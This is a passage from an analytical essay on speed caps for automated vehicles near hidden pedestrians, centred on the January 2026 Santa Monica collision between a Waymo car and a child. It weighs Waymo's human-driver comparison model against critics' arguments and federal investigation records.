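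The risk to pedestrians also depends on the vehicle. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety cites estimates that sport-utility vehicles and pickup trucks are two to three times as likely as smaller cars to kill a pedestrian they hit. Regulators could set a cap for each vehicle type, or a single cap for all automated vehicles, which would have to suit the tallest and bluntest of them.

A car can't reliably estimate a person's age from behind and has no information about someone hidden, so the cap should suit the most vulnerable person likely to be there. Near schools and care homes, that is a reason to keep the cap at zero until tests with child dummies and data on older people support a higher one. Elsewhere, a cap of 5 km/h is easier to defend than 10 km/h and still cuts the delay by a third.

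### Who should set the residual risk

All these methods depend on values that someone has to choose. Wang and colleagues leave the tolerance to the system's designers. The RSS paper proposes that regulators set its parameters, because they determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about others. It also suggests a target on society's behalf, inspired by air bags and aviation, of one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate it gives for human drivers.

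Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not decide alone which collisions a car does not have to avoid. They want companies to publish their risk analyses and justify their design decisions so that the public can debate what to accept. They point out that a developer chooses the speed for a whole fleet, whereas a human driver has to defend a single choice after an accident.

Such a debate might not end in agreement. Schneier (2025), in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, presents the argument that fewer deaths overall cannot by themselves justify the deaths that automated cars cause, just as a drug company could not excuse a death in a trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier finds the arguments on both sides compelling and expects public policy to be hard to settle.

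The case against leaving the choice to developers is strong, because the company and its passengers gain from a faster car while the person at the kerb bears the risk. Competition makes the problem worse, since a company that picks a cautious value loses customers to one that doesn't. A regulator can impose the same values on every developer, but it depends on developers for much of the evidence, including data on how often people step out in front of their cars.

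Members of the public could say how fast a car should pass a row of parked vans on their own street if someone told them how hard it would hit a child who ran out, but few could say what ε should be. Regulators could therefore ask them about the car's speed, set the speed bound and the impact cap to match the answer, and require companies to report every collision in which a person moved faster than the bound.

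## Applying the bound to a real collision: Santa Monica, January 2026

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl as she crossed a street near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Stopped traffic had hidden her until about a second before the impact. Waymo says its car braked better than an attentive human would have, but its critics say the car should have been going more slowly before she appeared.

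### The collision on 24th Street

The most detailed public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report dated 3 March from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 8:30 in the morning, the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She moved towards the front of her vehicle, then crossed quickly through the gap between it and the next one in the queue, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Suburban stood between her and the approaching Waymo.

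The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but still struck her, near its front-right headlight. She had come from its left, so she was already most of the way across its path. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries. It was daylight and the road was dry. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph stretch had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. Both were school zones.

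NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened the road safety regulator's own investigation, adds that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It describes the Suburban as double-parked, but the NTSB, citing video, places it in the queue. The difference matters because a planner that expects hidden pedestrians only between parked vehicles would overlook the gaps in a line of traffic.

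### Waymo's model of a human driver

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). An impact at that speed has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the comparison is right, the car's quick response helped her a great deal.

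Waymo calls the model NIEON, for a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe it in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. An analyst marks when the surprising event begins and when the evidence of it is complete. The shorter this interval, the sooner the model responds, according to a statistical relationship Waymo fitted to recordings of real drivers. The model then brakes increasingly hard, reaching a maximum of 8.3 m/s² in just under 0.3 seconds. It also tries swerving to each side while braking.

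Tying the response time to the situation is sensible. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a paper on how people time their actions in traffic, cites research in which a model with a fixed reaction time braked later than human drivers did in real near misses, so comparison with such a model can make an automated car look better than it is. NIEON is also demanding in some respects, since no real driver pays attention all the time. When Scanlon and colleagues simulated 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, the NIEON model prevented 10 of the collisions and Waymo's software prevented 12.

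However, the model copies everything the automated car did before the conflict began, including its speed, so the imaginary human in Santa Monica was also driving at 17 mph when the girl appeared. The comparison measures how well the car responded to her, but not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed for passing the queue.

Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the model tests only collision avoidance, which is the emergency response, and not conflict avoidance, which is everything a driver does to stay out of emergencies. Their examples of conflict avoidance include "managing occlusions". By Waymo's own definition, then, slowing down beside vehicles that might hide a child is conflict avoidance, which the 14 mph figure cannot measure.

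The same limitation affects the tests Waymo runs before putting new software on the road. In these tests, described in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), the software must have no more collisions and no more serious injuries than the model across each group of similar scenarios. The standard is stricter for the most vulnerable road users. The model responds faster in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, and a collision with a child counts as a serious injury event once the estimated risk of serious injury reaches 1.5%, compared with 10% for adult pedestrians.

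But if a new version of the software approached a row of stopped cars faster, the modelled human would approach faster too. At a high enough speed neither could avoid the child, so the software's performance would not get worse relative to the model's. Kusano and colleagues describe these tests as one of several methods for deciding whether the software is ready, so another method could reveal the problem. Simulated driving on recorded trips might do so, if somebody checks the car's speed near hidden spaces as well as counting its collisions.

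### How much the approach speed mattered

A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose the Waymo responded in half a second and braked at 6.86 m/s², like the automated car in the earlier examples. To slow from 17 to 6 mph before contact, it must have been about 7.5 m from the girl when she appeared, 1.2 seconds before it hit her. A human driver braking equally hard would have hit her at 14 mph if they had started braking 0.3 seconds later.

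The table keeps that distance and those response times the same and changes only the approach speed. The figures are illustrative, because Waymo has not published the distance or the car's actual response time.

| Approach speed | Impact speed, automated car | Impact speed, attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 22 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | 14 mph | 20 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | 9 mph |
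| 14 mph | stops in time | 5 mph |
| 13 mph | stops in time | stops in time |

At 15 mph, the automated car would have stopped with 85 cm to spare. At 16 mph, it would have just stopped in time, because in the actual collision it needed only another half a metre to stop. This conclusion is the same for any assumed response time from 0.2 to 1 second, but it depends on Waymo's rounded speeds, so the margin at 16 mph is too small to rely on.

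An attentive human who approached at 14 mph would have hit her at about 5 mph, slightly more gently than the Waymo did. Driving 3 mph slower would have made up for the human's slower reactions. Waymo's comparison excludes this possibility because it uses the same approach speed for both drivers.

Keeping to the 25 mph speed limit would not have protected the child, because the table shows that a Waymo driving at that speed would have hit her at 22 mph. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, points out that Waymos keep to the limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been a lot more severe. The table supports his second point.

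On the same assumptions, the car had left the 15 mph zone only about 5 m before the girl came into view. The NTSB's account does not include the car's speed inside that zone. If the car left it at 15 mph, gentle acceleration could have brought it to 17 mph by the time she appeared. A slower zone that ended a few car lengths further on might have prevented the collision.

### What the speed rules would have allowed

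The arrival-time rule requires the car to have stopped before anyone could reach its path. From 17 mph, the automated car from the earlier examples needs 1.6 seconds to respond and stop. The time a child would have needed to come out of the queue depends on the lateral gap between the Suburban and the Waymo's path. The NTSB has not reported that gap, so the table covers several gaps and speed bounds. It illustrates what the rule would require on a street like this one and does not reconstruct the collision.

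| Lateral gap | Bound of 2.0 m/s | Bound of 2.78 m/s | Bound of 4.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 km/h | 0 km/h | 0 km/h |
| 1.5 m | 6 km/h | 1 km/h | 0 km/h |
| 2 m | 12 km/h | 5 km/h | 0 km/h |

Even the most lenient combination allows less than half the Waymo's actual 27 km/h. The rule would permit that speed only if the gap were at least 3.2 m with a bound of 2.0 m/s, or at least 6.4 m with a bound of 4.0 m/s.

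Judging from the point of impact, the girl covered roughly 2.7 to 3.7 m in the 1.2 seconds after she appeared, if the car was about 2 m wide and the gap was 1 to 2 m. Her average speed was then 2.2 to 3.0 m/s. A bound of 2.0 m/s would probably have been too low, while 2.78 m/s, the speed of a young child running, would have been about right.

The rule requires 12 km/h or less, even though about 25 km/h (16 mph) would have spared this girl, because it has to cover the worst case. A planner must choose the car's speed without being able to predict when a child will come out. The girl appeared when the car was still about 7.5 m away. If she had set off slightly later, the car might have been only 3 m away, and slowing by 1 mph would have made little difference.

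The other two ways of satisfying the guarantee would not have helped much. The car needs 8 m to stop from 17 mph. If each vehicle in the queue took up about 7 m, there was nearly always another gap less than 8 m ahead. The car could have passed a gap before a child reached its path only if it was already very close to that gap.

The delay would have been modest at the more lenient settings. Driving past 35 m of queuing vehicles takes 4.6 seconds at 17 mph. Driving at 12 km/h would add about 6 seconds, and driving at 5 km/h would add about 21, not counting the time to slow down and speed up. Where the rule gives a speed of zero, the car would have to wait for the queue to move or take another street. If the rule allowed impacts at up to 10 km/h, about the speed at which the Waymo hit her, the highest speed in the table would rise to 22 km/h (14 mph), still slower than the car was going.

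The Waymo would also have been at fault for its speed under Mobileye's original rules, which require the car to be slower on average than the hidden pedestrian it hits. On the assumptions above, the Waymo averaged 22 km/h after the girl appeared, and she averaged no more than 11 km/h. A court or regulator using the later version of the rules would probably not blame the Waymo.

### Whether a careful driver would have been slower

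Philip Koopman, who had earlier proposed that cars adjust their assumptions when children are nearby, thinks Waymo chose the wrong comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that the standard should be a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks before anyone runs out. He writes that a child coming out from among stopped vehicles during school drop-off is not an exotic event. He also objects to Waymo's statement that the child entered the road "suddenly", since anyone coming out from behind an SUV would presumably appear suddenly.

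Koopman went further in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), suggesting that a careful driver might have avoided the street altogether. He noted that older drivers have much better safety records than young drivers, despite their slower reflexes. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser who now runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, said Waymo should release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

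Waymo defends itself publicly by citing the comparison with the modelled human as evidence of its software's "material safety benefit". This addresses the claim that a human would have braked better, but not Koopman's argument, because his careful driver would have been going more slowly when the braking started.

Koopman's criticism is also incomplete. He contrasts a careful driver with a robot that drives at the posted limit until it detects an imminent collision, but this car was going 8 mph below the limit. It may have slowed down because of the queue and the children, or it may have been speeding up after its turn. Koopman acknowledges that nobody outside the company knows whether the car had adapted to the situation. He also doesn't say how fast a careful driver would have gone.

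It would help to record how fast human drivers pass the same queue on school mornings. If most of them drive at 20 mph or more, Waymo could fairly say that its car was more cautious than ordinary traffic. But that would not make 17 mph a careful speed, since many parents in a hurry take risks they shouldn't. The stronger argument against 17 mph is that at 13 mph even the modelled human would have stopped in time, and passing the whole queue would have taken less than two seconds longer.

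Koopman is therefore right that the 14 mph figure doesn't show the collision was unavoidable. Whether the car was careless is harder to judge, because that depends on what its software had detected and why it chose the speed it did.

### The federal investigations

On 28 January, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the young pedestrians, a question Waymo's model does not address. The agency is also examining how the software is meant to behave around schools, including whether it keeps to posted limits. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles.

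NHTSA later sent Waymo more specific questions. It asked how the cars identify school zones and work out the speed limit there, and how they detect children and groups of children. It requested video of the 30 seconds before the collision, together with the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go. Those records could show whether the software had treated the gaps in the queue as places where a child might be, and whether that affected the car's speed. NHTSA also asked about design changes already made or expected within 120 days. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but not the answers.

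The NTSB is investigating separately and intends to issue safety recommendations. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) explains that it cannot enforce them. By early December 2026, neither the NTSB nor NHTSA had announced a conclusion about the collision. In November, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported a further NHTSA inquiry, which covers 2,895 vehicles but concerns their behaviour around school buses.

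We can't answer NHTSA's question from Waymo's overall safety record either. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. A fleet can have that record and still drive too fast past queues outside schools, because such places account for a tiny share of its mileage.
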